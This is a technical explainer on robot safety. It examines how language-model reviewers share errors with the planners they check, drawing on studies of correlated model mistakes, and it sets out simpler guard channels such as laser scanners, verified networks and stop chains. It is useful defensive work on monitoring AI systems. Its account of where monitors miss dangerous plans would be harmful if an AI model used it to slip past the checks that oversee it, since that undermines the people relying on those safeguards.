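In a hypothetical test, the reviewer misses 10, or 5%, of 200 dangerous plans that engineers wrote by hand. It misses 80, or 40%, of 200 dangerous plans that the planner wrote. The second miss rate is 8 times the first, so a dangerous plan gets through on one hazardous request in 125, rather than the one in 1,000 implied by the 5% rate. Ghanem's article is about software security and presents the idea as a hypothesis to test, so it gives no such ratio for real models. Other researchers have measured related quantities.

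### How often two models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For every pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

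These figures cover only the cases where both models fail, not how often that happens. Whether the two wrong answers match matters if the reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the planner's, because a mismatch still reveals a problem. If the reviewer would also be wrong in half of the cases where the planner errs, and the two agree in 60% of those, then 30% of the planner's errors go unnoticed. But a reviewer that only calls a plan safe or unsafe can be wrong about a dangerous plan only by calling it safe, so every such mistake leaves the danger undetected.

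Kim and colleagues also used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. The table shows the change in agreement associated with each feature.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not consistently known |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

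On Helm, how often two models made the same mistake depended far more on their accuracy than on their developer. When both models were wrong, two accurate models from different companies typically gave the same wrong answer more often than two average models from the same company. Part of this may come from the questions, because if the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and appear to share an error. The result is still a reason to doubt that two leading models will make unrelated mistakes.

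The developer's name can also be a poor guide to whether two particular models make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, so a designer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

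The team then used single models as judges, each marking other models' answers correct if they matched its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer or model family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. On a robot, a weak reviewer could therefore miss the planner's mistakes and block many of its good plans.

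### Programs written by different models

The most detailed evidence on joint failures comes from code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) adapted the Knight-Leveson experiment, using language models as the programmers. Twelve models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The prompts made a plain request, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. The team discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

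If two programs fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_1F_2/T$ failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should share 0.9 failures. The team measured how many standard deviations the actual number of shared failures was above this average. If the programs in the example shared all three failures, the excess would be 3 standard deviations. Across real pairs, the excess averaged 2.0 on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Using two different models instead of one reduced the excess by only 0.4 on ordinary inputs and 0.8 on edge cases.

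Some of this excess arises because some tests are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but a joint failure is equally harmful whatever caused it.

To measure how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of redundancy, the team combined programs by majority vote. A single program passed all tests for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for three programs with voting and 91% for five. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and voting among five gave 44%. The next table shows the breakdown for three programs.

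| Feature | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% of the possible gain | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which weakens the case for using one model with two prompts as planner and reviewer. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts tested all asked for a program, while a reviewer's prompt asks for faults in an existing plan. A model might notice a fault when asked to look for one, even if it would have made the same mistake itself.

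Choosing models well helped more than adding more models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures were least related, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right on 98% of problems, compared with 97% for GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini together.

The team also examined about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without accounting for how its cells were arranged. Two models that fail on different test cases may therefore still share an underlying error, and could fail together on untested cases.

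### More reviewers, or a discussion

Enlarging a panel of models may do little to correct errors they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 15 small open models and 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been random and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. About 91% of the variation in error came from differences between questions, so asking the same model again mostly repeated its mistake.

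They express this as an effective number of independent answers. If two answers have errors with correlation $\rho$, then $N$ answers are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

At the measured correlation of 0.906, thirty answers from copies of the same model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. The correlation between answers from different models was 0.59, so thirty of those are equivalent to about 1.7.

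Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread between the copies' answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. So if a planner and a reviewer debate a plan until they agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit for an unlimited number of models that answer yes-or-no questions. If each model errs with probability $\epsilon$, and a hidden common difficulty correlates their errors with strength $\rho$, even the best way of combining their answers errs with probability

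$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\epsilon = 5\%$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 1%, so an infinite panel would make errors only five times rarer. The formula assumes that the errors follow one particular model of dependence, a Gaussian copula, so its exact value is less reliable than the conclusion that a limit exists.

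### Two agents on 18,000 tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured what happens when the second agent runs the same model as the first. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, and passed its result to the second. The second agent ran the same model in a third of the tasks, and in the rest it ran either a smaller model from the same vendor or a model from another vendor. Ordinary code scored the results, so no language model's judgement could distort them.

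When both agents used the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177 (90.0%). Pairing different models weakened the association between failures, but using models from different vendors did not consistently weaken it further.

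The most useful figure for judging a backup is how often the second agent succeeded when the first had failed. This rate can be calculated from the published counts.

| Second agent | Tasks on which the first agent failed | Second agent succeeded on |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,366 | 189 (8%) |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 2,355 | 66 (3%) |
| Model from another vendor | 2,276 | 289 (13%) |

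A different model makes a better backup only if it is also competent. The smaller model shared fewer of its failures with the first agent than a copy did, but it failed on half of all tasks, so it was the backup that succeeded least often on tasks the first agent had failed.

These percentages probably underestimate what a reviewer could do, because a bad result from the first agent can spoil the second agent's work, and neither agent was assigned to look for the other's mistakes. But passing on bad results can't explain all the shared failures. In a side experiment, two copies worked on the same tasks without seeing each other's output, and both still failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

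The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its first author lists a company affiliation. The main model is small by current standards and fails on 39% of tasks, a rate no safety engineer would accept. But a stronger first agent didn't make the second a better backup. When Grok 4.5 took the first role, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent also failed on all 33. That is a small sample, and bad handoffs may account for many of these shared failures. In the paper's favour, the team registered its main hypotheses in advance, including one about vendors that the data didn't support.

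### A guarantee that does not assume independence

Because agents fail together, Bhardwaj and colleagues replace the product of reliabilities with a lower limit based on joint results. In a hypothetical example, three agents each succeed on 90% of tasks. From these rates alone, the Fréchet bounds show only that all three succeed together on 70% to 90% of tasks. If every pair succeeds together on 88%, then the first agent succeeds on 2% of tasks where the second fails, and on 2% where the third fails. All three must therefore succeed together on at least 90 − 2 − 2 = 86% of tasks, and at most 88%. It also follows that all three fail on 6% to 8% of tasks, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent.

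Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the lowest chance that all four succeed across all the probabilities for these patterns that fit the measured rates. To allow for sampling error, each rate can take any value within a Clopper-Pearson interval around its measured value. The intervals are wide enough to contain all the true rates at once with 95% confidence. The result is a lower bound that holds at that confidence under any dependence between the agents, as long as the tasks are independent draws from the mix the system will encounter.

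For the four agents on 717 tasks, this gives the floor of 0.2455 from single agents and pairs, and 0.4116 with groups of three added. The extra rates raise the floor because they leave less room for sampling errors to add up. Writing $P_{12}$ for the chance that agents 1 and 2 both succeed, the pairs guarantee that

$$P_{1234} \geq P_{12} + P_{13} + P_{14} - 2P_1$$

and the groups of three guarantee that

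$$P_{1234} \geq P_{123} + P_{124} - P_{12}$$

With 717 tasks, each rate can be off by about 5 percentage points. In the worst case, five such errors add up in the first inequality, because $P_1$ counts twice, and they lower its limit from about 51% to about 25%. Only three add up in the second, which lowers its limit from about 53% to about 37%. The linear program finds a better combination of the rates and gives a limit of 41%.

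The floor applies to a chain in which every agent has to succeed, so it doesn't limit how often a reviewer misses the planner's mistakes. It is also lower than necessary here, because all four agents ran on the same tasks and counting their joint successes supports a floor of about 50%. The method is useful when engineers have tested only some of the agents together. With one planner and one reviewer, they can count the joint failures directly. Both results apply only to the tasks, model versions and arrangement tested.

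Engineers who watch results come in may also be tempted to stop testing as soon as the results look good. The paper offers a second certificate that allows for this. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the system succeeds at most 80% of the time. The stake starts at 1, and with one suitable choice of bet, each success multiplies it by 1.125 and each failure halves it. Engineers can reject the claim once the stake reaches 20, which takes 26 successes if there are no failures. If the claim is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the engineers check the results.

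### What two models may have in common

Ghanem lists six things two models can share and points out that choosing another vendor addresses only some of them. The table adapts the list to a planner and a reviewer on a robot.

| Shared origin | How it could hide a dangerous plan | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Neither model has read much about a hazard that people rarely write down | Very little, since developers seldom disclose the text in detail |
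| Base model | Both companies adapted the same open model and kept its blind spots | The model's documentation, if it names the base model |
| Safety training and evaluation sets | Both developers tuned their models on the same public hazards | The published evaluations, but rarely the training examples |
| Prompts, tools and scene description | Both models read that the aisle is empty | Everything, since the robot's designers control it |
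| Method of checking | Both models judge by what usually sounds safe | Whether any check uses fixed rules or measurements instead |
| Written specification | It doesn't mention which way a blade should point, so a plan can follow it and still be dangerous | Everything, by having someone who knows the work review it |

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a shared base model matters, but the buyer has the least access to the base model and the training text. Even Kim and colleagues could not consistently find the architecture of proprietary models.

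The shared scene description may be the easiest problem to fix. If the reviewer gets its own camera image from another viewpoint, it might see the person the detector missed. Designers can also give the reviewer a list of hazards specific to the workshop. They can use Ghanem's ratio to test whatever they can't inspect, because it doesn't require knowing how the vendors built their models.

### How far this applies to robot plans

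All of these measurements come from text and code: exam questions, estimates, programs and office tasks. A brief search found no measurement of how often a planner and a language-model reviewer miss the same danger in a robot's plan.

*VerifyLLM* (2025) uses a language model to check robot plans before execution, but the errors it counts are missing, superfluous and misordered steps, most of which harm nobody. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compares 23 models as planners on 1,044 difficult tasks. Among the five models best at producing workable plans, nearly all remaining failures were safety failures. In one example, a kitchen robot adds salt without tasting the dish first. Every step in that plan works, so a reviewer has to notice the missing step. All 23 models were given the same tasks, so researchers could use the individual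 results to count how often two planners fail on the same task.

Shared errors could be either more or less common on robots than elsewhere. If a planner and a reviewer use the same faulty scene description, they will share its errors, whichever models they run. But the reviewer only has to recognise that a plan is dangerous, not find a good one, and recent models recognise most hazards in written descriptions. Engineers can settle the question for a particular robot only by testing the reviewer on dangerous plans produced by that robot's planner.

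### What a reviewer is still worth

A reviewer can be useful without being independent of the planner. In the invented test, it caught 60% of the planner's dangerous plans, which made them 2.5 times rarer. With a sample of 200 plans, engineers could claim a factor of about 2.2 with 95% confidence. They would have claimed a factor of 20 if they had used the reviewer's miss rate on plans written by hand. Reviewing a plan takes only a few seconds before the robot sets off, so the delay rarely matters.

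Where possible, designers should pick a reviewer that is a different model from the planner and at least about as capable. The code experiment supports using different models rather than copies, and the 18,000 tasks show that a weak second model can hurt performance. Designers should also count the harmless plans the reviewer rejects.

None of this brings the pair near the failure rates that a performance level requires. If designers can write a fixed rule against a hazard, such as a ban on carrying an uncovered blade, they don't need a language model to enforce it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that an independently verified check blocks plans that break such a rule, however often the planner writes them.

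## Safety channels and monitors that are simpler than the AI they guard

A language model that reviews plans is about as hard to assess as the planner itself, so engineers who need a failure rate often guard the AI with something much simpler. The cameras, predictor, planner and decision module operate the robot, but a separate channel with few parts and its own performance level can slow or stop the robot regardless of their commands. On the fetching robot, this channel is the laser scanner.

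### From scanner to standstill

The scanner sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to measure the distance to the nearest object in each direction. It compares these distances with the stored outline of an area of floor called the protective field. If something stays inside the field for a couple of sweeps, the scanner switches off its outputs. A safety controller then applies the brakes, and the robot stands still until the field is clear. No step involves recognising a person, so a cardboard box in the field also stops the robot.

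The field has to be long enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. The separation formula $S = KT + C$ from ISO 13855 covers the person's movement, and for a robot that is itself driving, designers have to add its own travel:

$$S = K\,T + \left(v\,T_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right) + C, \qquad T = T_r + \frac{v}{a}$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $T_r$ the reaction time before braking begins, and $a$ the deceleration. $K$ is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching hand. The intrusion allowance $C$ depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, Ding and colleagues give it as $8(d-14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects down to 30 millimetres needs an allowance of 0.13 metres.

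Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.25 metres for an industrial arm. If the fetching robot had the same values, it would need these distances:

| Robot's speed | Time to standstill | Person walks | Robot travels | Allowance | Separation needed |
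|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.75 s | 1.20 m | 0.68 m | 0.25 m | 2.13 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.35 s | 0.56 m | 0.13 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |

Solving the same equation for the speed gives a limit for each distance $d$ to the nearest person:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{K^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d-C)} - aT_r - K$$

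At 1 metre, the robot may drive at 0.56 metres per second, and below 0.49 metres it has to stand still.

Simpler rules can fail to prevent a collision. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* (2026) limits an example robot to 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and to 0.5 within 1 metre, and requires its distance from the person to always exceed its braking distance. With the values above, a robot driving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.13 metres to stop, so it would satisfy all three rules 0.6 metres from a person. But if the person is walking towards it, she covers 0.56 metres in the time it needs to stop, so they touch before it has stopped.

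The protective field has to change with the robot's speed, so it matters which component selects it. In the fault tree for the narrow aisle, the robot switched the scanner to a smaller field to avoid constant false stops. With a field of 0.70 metres, it should drive at no more than 0.25 metres per second. If the rated safety controller selects the field and enforces the matching speed, a bad route only delays the robot. If the navigation software selects the field, one error can reduce the scanner's protection just where the cameras work poorly.

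A robot that stops for everything gets less work done. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work by an arm, with recorded human movements nearby. An arm that followed the speed limit above averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. A controller that let the arm swerve around the person completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path. Their preferred controller allows only small deviations, which reduced the average path error by 63% compared with the swerving arm. Both new controllers also use the person's acceleration, so they need a camera to track 18 points on the body and a radar to check the position. Part of the productivity gain therefore comes from putting person tracking back into the safety function.

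### A channel that may be perfect

As discussed earlier, engineers should be wary of multiplying the failure rates of two channels, but Littlewood and Rushby found a related multiplication that they may use. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and had a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might contain no design faults.

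Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail dangerously because of its design, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. They assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. This gives

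$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A\,p_B$$

The probabilities can be multiplied because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. In the foggy yard, a camera miss was evidence of fog, and fog made the scanner more likely to miss too. But the scanner's software either contains a mistake or doesn't, whatever the weather, so knowing that the camera has failed on this demand doesn't change the probability that the mistake exists. The covariance, which was the unknown quantity in Littlewood and Miller's formula for two failure rates, is zero here because a fixed property of B can't vary with the difficulty of the demand.

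The calculation so far treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known, but assessors only have beliefs about them, and these beliefs can be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors may start to worry that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $C$ for such common causes (not the $C$ in the distance formula) and assume that the system always fails if one is present:

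$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are now the assessors' estimates. In the example, $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $P_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $P_B$ is $10^{-2}$, so the system fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 demands. Improving both channels cannot lower this bound below $C$. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ were both $10^{-4}$, their product would be $10^{-8}$, but the bound would be about $10^{-5}$. The value of $C$ follows British nuclear guidance, which recommends $10^{-5}$ as the lowest probability to claim for common-cause faults.

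With the same three values, the fetching robot would fail to stop for at most one approaching person in 50,000. If someone approaches every two hours, the rate is at most $10^{-5}$ failures per hour, which is the boundary between PL a and PL b. This rate covers only design faults, so hardware failures would add to it.

### Estimating the chance of perfection

Engineers have no established way to arrive at a figure like one in 100 for the chance that a channel is imperfect. A failed test shows that a channel is imperfect, but successful tests alone, however many, don't give the probability that it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby would base the estimate on the simplicity of the design, failure-free testing and, ideally, a mathematical proof that the software meets its safety requirements. They consider values from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ credible, but admit that nobody has experience with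 such assessments.

Engineers could try to replace the judgement with a count of faulty channels. If a company had built 300 channels by the same process and none had turned out to contain a dangerous design fault, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of channels built that way contain one. To claim a proportion below $10^{-4}$, it would need about 30,000 such channels. Even then, it would be counting any channel with an undiscovered fault as perfect.

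The bound leaves some room for a poor estimate, because a channel with one obscure fault would still catch most of A's failures. If an imperfect B misses only a tenth of them, the probability that both fail is a tenth of $p_A\,p_B$.

Littlewood and Rushby also report a method, from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo, that doesn't assume the assessors' beliefs are independent. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%, so the assessors can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. However, a 15% doubt is a lot for a safety claim.

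### Perfect software with the wrong limit

A channel can only be perfect with respect to a particular property, such as "the robot stops whenever something enters the protective field". The fetching robot's scanner could have this property and still miss someone who leans into the aisle above its beam. If the requirement is to stop for every person in the way, the scanner is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is no better than the one for the camera path alone.

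Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the two questions separately. How well a monitored property matches the real danger varies from demand to demand, so engineers must estimate it as a failure rate. Suppose one in 1,000 people in the robot's way is above the beam, and the camera path misses one in 50 of those (both figures are invented). That adds $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to the failure probability, as much as everything else in the example combined. Engineers can find the camera path's miss rate only by testing the cameras on people leaning over the beam.

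Littlewood and Rushby discuss two aircraft incidents that show how much depends on which property a monitor checks. In one of them, in 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer was calculating the right commands for the fuel pumps but couldn't send them. Separate equipment monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, because that goes wrong much earlier and rarely for harmless reasons.

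The robot's designers face the same choice. They can monitor whether the person detector is running, or they can measure the distance to the nearest object, which is a more direct measure of the danger. Letting the AI overrule the monitor would repeat the A340's mistake. NVIDIA's forklift design does something similar by turning off the truck's own protection when the cameras show an empty loading area.

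The other incident involved a false alarm. In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but the plane really was rolling that fast. A monitor can therefore introduce a new risk, so Littlewood and Rushby include false alarms when they calculate the total risk. A robot arm that freezes whenever it measures an implausible force could trap someone's hand.

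### Hot cups, knives and bear repellent

A scanner stops the robot when it detects a person, but it doesn't respond to what the robot is carrying. Keeping the robot still or limiting its arm's force during a handover doesn't help if the robot is holding out a scalding cup or a knife, blade first.

Michael Bearman's article *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, in EHS Today, describes an accident of this kind. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. According to Bearman, the robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system didn't account for the contents of the can. He argues that a risk assessment of the site is where such a gap would be caught. The American standard for industrial mobile robots now requires companies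 that deploy the robots to do one.

Designers can make some of these hazards measurable by a simple channel. A temperature sensor in the gripper could keep it closed around a hot cup. A tool drawer could release knives only in a locked sheath. But each measure covers one hazard that someone anticipated, and a robot that takes spoken requests will meet others.

In their paper on modular guardrails, Kim and colleagues distinguish action safety from decision safety, and for this reason they propose two gates. A decision gate examines each plan and can reject it or ask the user a question. An action gate checks every motor command against physical limits. It must be impossible to bypass either gate. Monitors supply both with information about risk, and engineers can test and replace each part separately.

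In one example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitors respond to the danger by requiring a larger distance from the child, such as 1 metre instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand.

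### Should safety be part of the model?

Some researchers would rather train safe behaviour into the main model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on human feedback or written principles can greatly change how a model behaves. A well-trained model might also respond to hazards that no written rule covers, and it can take the task into account. In the pan example, it could choose a safe place to put the pan down without outside intervention.

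Kim and colleagues object that such training puts no separate check between the model's decisions and the motors. If the model makes a bad decision because a situation is unlike its training data, nothing else stops the robot from acting on it. Catastrophic failures are also rare in real data, so the model has few examples to learn from.

This argument is convincing for distance, speed and force, which a simple channel can measure and limit without understanding the task. It is weaker for the decision gate, which may need a language model to recognise that a plan is dangerous, with the shared errors described in the previous section. Kim and colleagues say that a guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to ensure even for models from different companies. They support the architecture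 with scenarios, not experiments, so their paper doesn't show how many dangerous plans the decision gate would catch.

### FEARL: a small network that a program can check

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a design that falls between the two positions. Their system, FEARL, splits the robot's controller into a large model and a small neural network. The large model condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network receives this list and direct readings from a safety sensor, then chooses the next action. In the indoor navigation task, the sensor is a lidar with 11 rays, and the actions are turning left, turning right and driving forward.

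The small network has two layers of 32 units, few enough for a program to analyse. Before the robot runs, the program divides the network's possible inputs into regions and certifies those in which the network's outputs satisfy every safety rule. For instance, a rule could forbid driving forward when the rays ahead are short. The certification covers every possible list from the large model, so in a certified region, even a complete hallucination shouldn't make the robot break a rule. Outside the certified regions, a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones.

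| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

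The shield removed all violations. In the third row, it replaced only about one action in 90, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. Corsi and colleagues point out that a shield's replacement action is safe but not necessarily good for the task, which is an argument for also training the model so that the shield intervenes less often.

They then ran the indoor task on a real robot. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot never collided and reached its goal 11 times (61.1%). In 18 runs without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided 5 times (27.8%). The shield seems to have turned dangerous failures into safe ones, in which the robot just didn't arrive. With so few runs, the collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%.

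The certificate is weaker than a proof of perfection. The program samples each region, and Corsi and colleagues set it to allow violations in up to 0.5% of the certified volume, with 99.99% confidence in the simulated tasks. That volume counts all combinations of inputs equally, but a robot encounters some far more often than others. Their limit on the violation rate in use is

$$\text{violation rate} \leq \rho \times \bar{d} \times \mu$$

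where $\rho$ is the 0.5%, $\mu$ the certified share of the inputs and $\bar{d}$ the density of the robot's situations where they cluster most, relative to an even spread. If $\bar{d}$ were 100, the limit for the custom indoor model would be 39%, and if it were 1,000, the limit would exceed 100% and mean nothing. With 11 lidar distances and 12 other inputs, strong clustering is likely. The zeros in the table are therefore better evidence than the formula, and 100 test runs without a violation only limit the rate to about 3% per run.

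The indoor rules also use only current distances, so they don't account for how fast a person is approaching. Like a scanner, FEARL misses hazards that can't be identified from distance readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup near the edge of a table.

### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

The fetching robot has wheels, so the simple channel can on its own bring it to a safe state. Once the brakes hold, the robot stays in place without software or electricity. A humanoid robot that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is standing upright, which requires its balancing software to keep working.

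Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied this problem with a Unitree G1, a humanoid that carried small cubes between two stations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and software on the robot relayed a halt command to the balancing software. At this point, an ordinary emergency stop, such as the Siemens example rated PL e, cuts the power with contactors, which the humanoid lacks.

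| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Command travels by radio | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms |
| Software on the robot receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced halt | 300–1,000 ms |

The estimated worst case is about 1.1 seconds, in which a walking person covers 1.8 metres, more than the width of the cell. This total appears to use the usual radio delay. If the command instead takes 192 milliseconds, the point at which the robot stops by itself, the total is 1.27 seconds and the person covers 2 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain.

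Braking too abruptly can make a walking robot fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Needless stops are therefore a safety concern, since the robot could lose its balance each time.

In the only stop test with reported results, the team interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. With only twelve stops, the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Even one fall in 1,000 stops, at one stop per eight-hour shift, would mean $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ falls per hour. That rate is too high for even the lowest performance level, however well the light curtain and safety controller work.

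Ding and colleagues give no $PFH_D$ for the part of the chain on the robot. The onboard computer isn't safety-rated, nobody has established how the balancing software behaves when something fails, and no standard yet covers this reaction. They mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely. It could make falls rarer, but they don't think it would provide a certifiable failure rate by itself. For now, they recommend limiting the walking speed, reducing how often the robot has to stop, and using physical means to protect people if it falls.

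### May AI carry a safety function?

Bearman wants AI to choose routes and learn from repeated trips, while a separate layer with fixed, verifiable logic monitors distance and speed and stops the robot. He argues that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, and that such a system has no true fail-safe. He compares its errors to a chatbot's invented answers, but in a warehouse vehicle that can weigh 3,000 pounds. MarketScale introduces him as Chief Administrative and Safety Officer of Vecna Robotics, which sells robots to the warehouses he advises.

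He contrasts verifiable logic with "probabilistic judgment", but a performance level is also partly a statement about probability, since relays fail too. The practical difference is that engineers know how often relays fail but rarely know how often a learned detector does.

NVIDIA takes the opposite view in its announcement of Halos for Robotics, the safety platform Agility is using for person detection. The company claims that traditional safety methods no longer work once robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". It describes part of its robot computer as "SIL 3 capable". SIL, or safety integrity level, is the scale used in IEC 61508, and SIL 3 covers the same range of hourly failure rates as PL e. "Capable" means that developers could use the part in a function of that level, not that a complete function has that rating.

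NVIDIA also lists more than 22,000 diagnostic mechanisms in the chip, which detect hardware faults. But a person detector can miss someone crouching even when the hardware works perfectly, so the chip's rating is a poor guide to how often the detector misses people. Both versions of the robot software were in early access at the time of the announcement. NVIDIA is helping to write the rules for its own products through leading roles in the groups behind IEC 61508 and a coming standard on AI in safety functions.

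Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) seems to describe a counterexample to Bearman's rule. The company says that its fast arm uses "Physical AI" to work without a fence, and that SGS Fimko, a Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, has certified all 47 of the arm's safety functions to PL d. The certificate covers ISO 10218-1, which applies to the arm alone, so a buyer still has to assess the arm together with its tool and task.

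The press release doesn't say whether any certified function uses a learned model. It describes range-based detection of moving objects, which could work much like a scanner. If so, the MR-1 follows Bearman's rule, with AI doing the work and a distance measurement protecting people. A buyer could find out by asking which sensors and software the certificate covers.

"Never" is probably too strong in principle. Thumm and colleagues calculated a failure rate for learned motion prediction that was just inside the range for PL d, although their test data came from a single person. But neither NVIDIA nor Mantis gives a failure rate for learned detection in its announcement, so buyers have little reason yet to depart from Bearman's rule.

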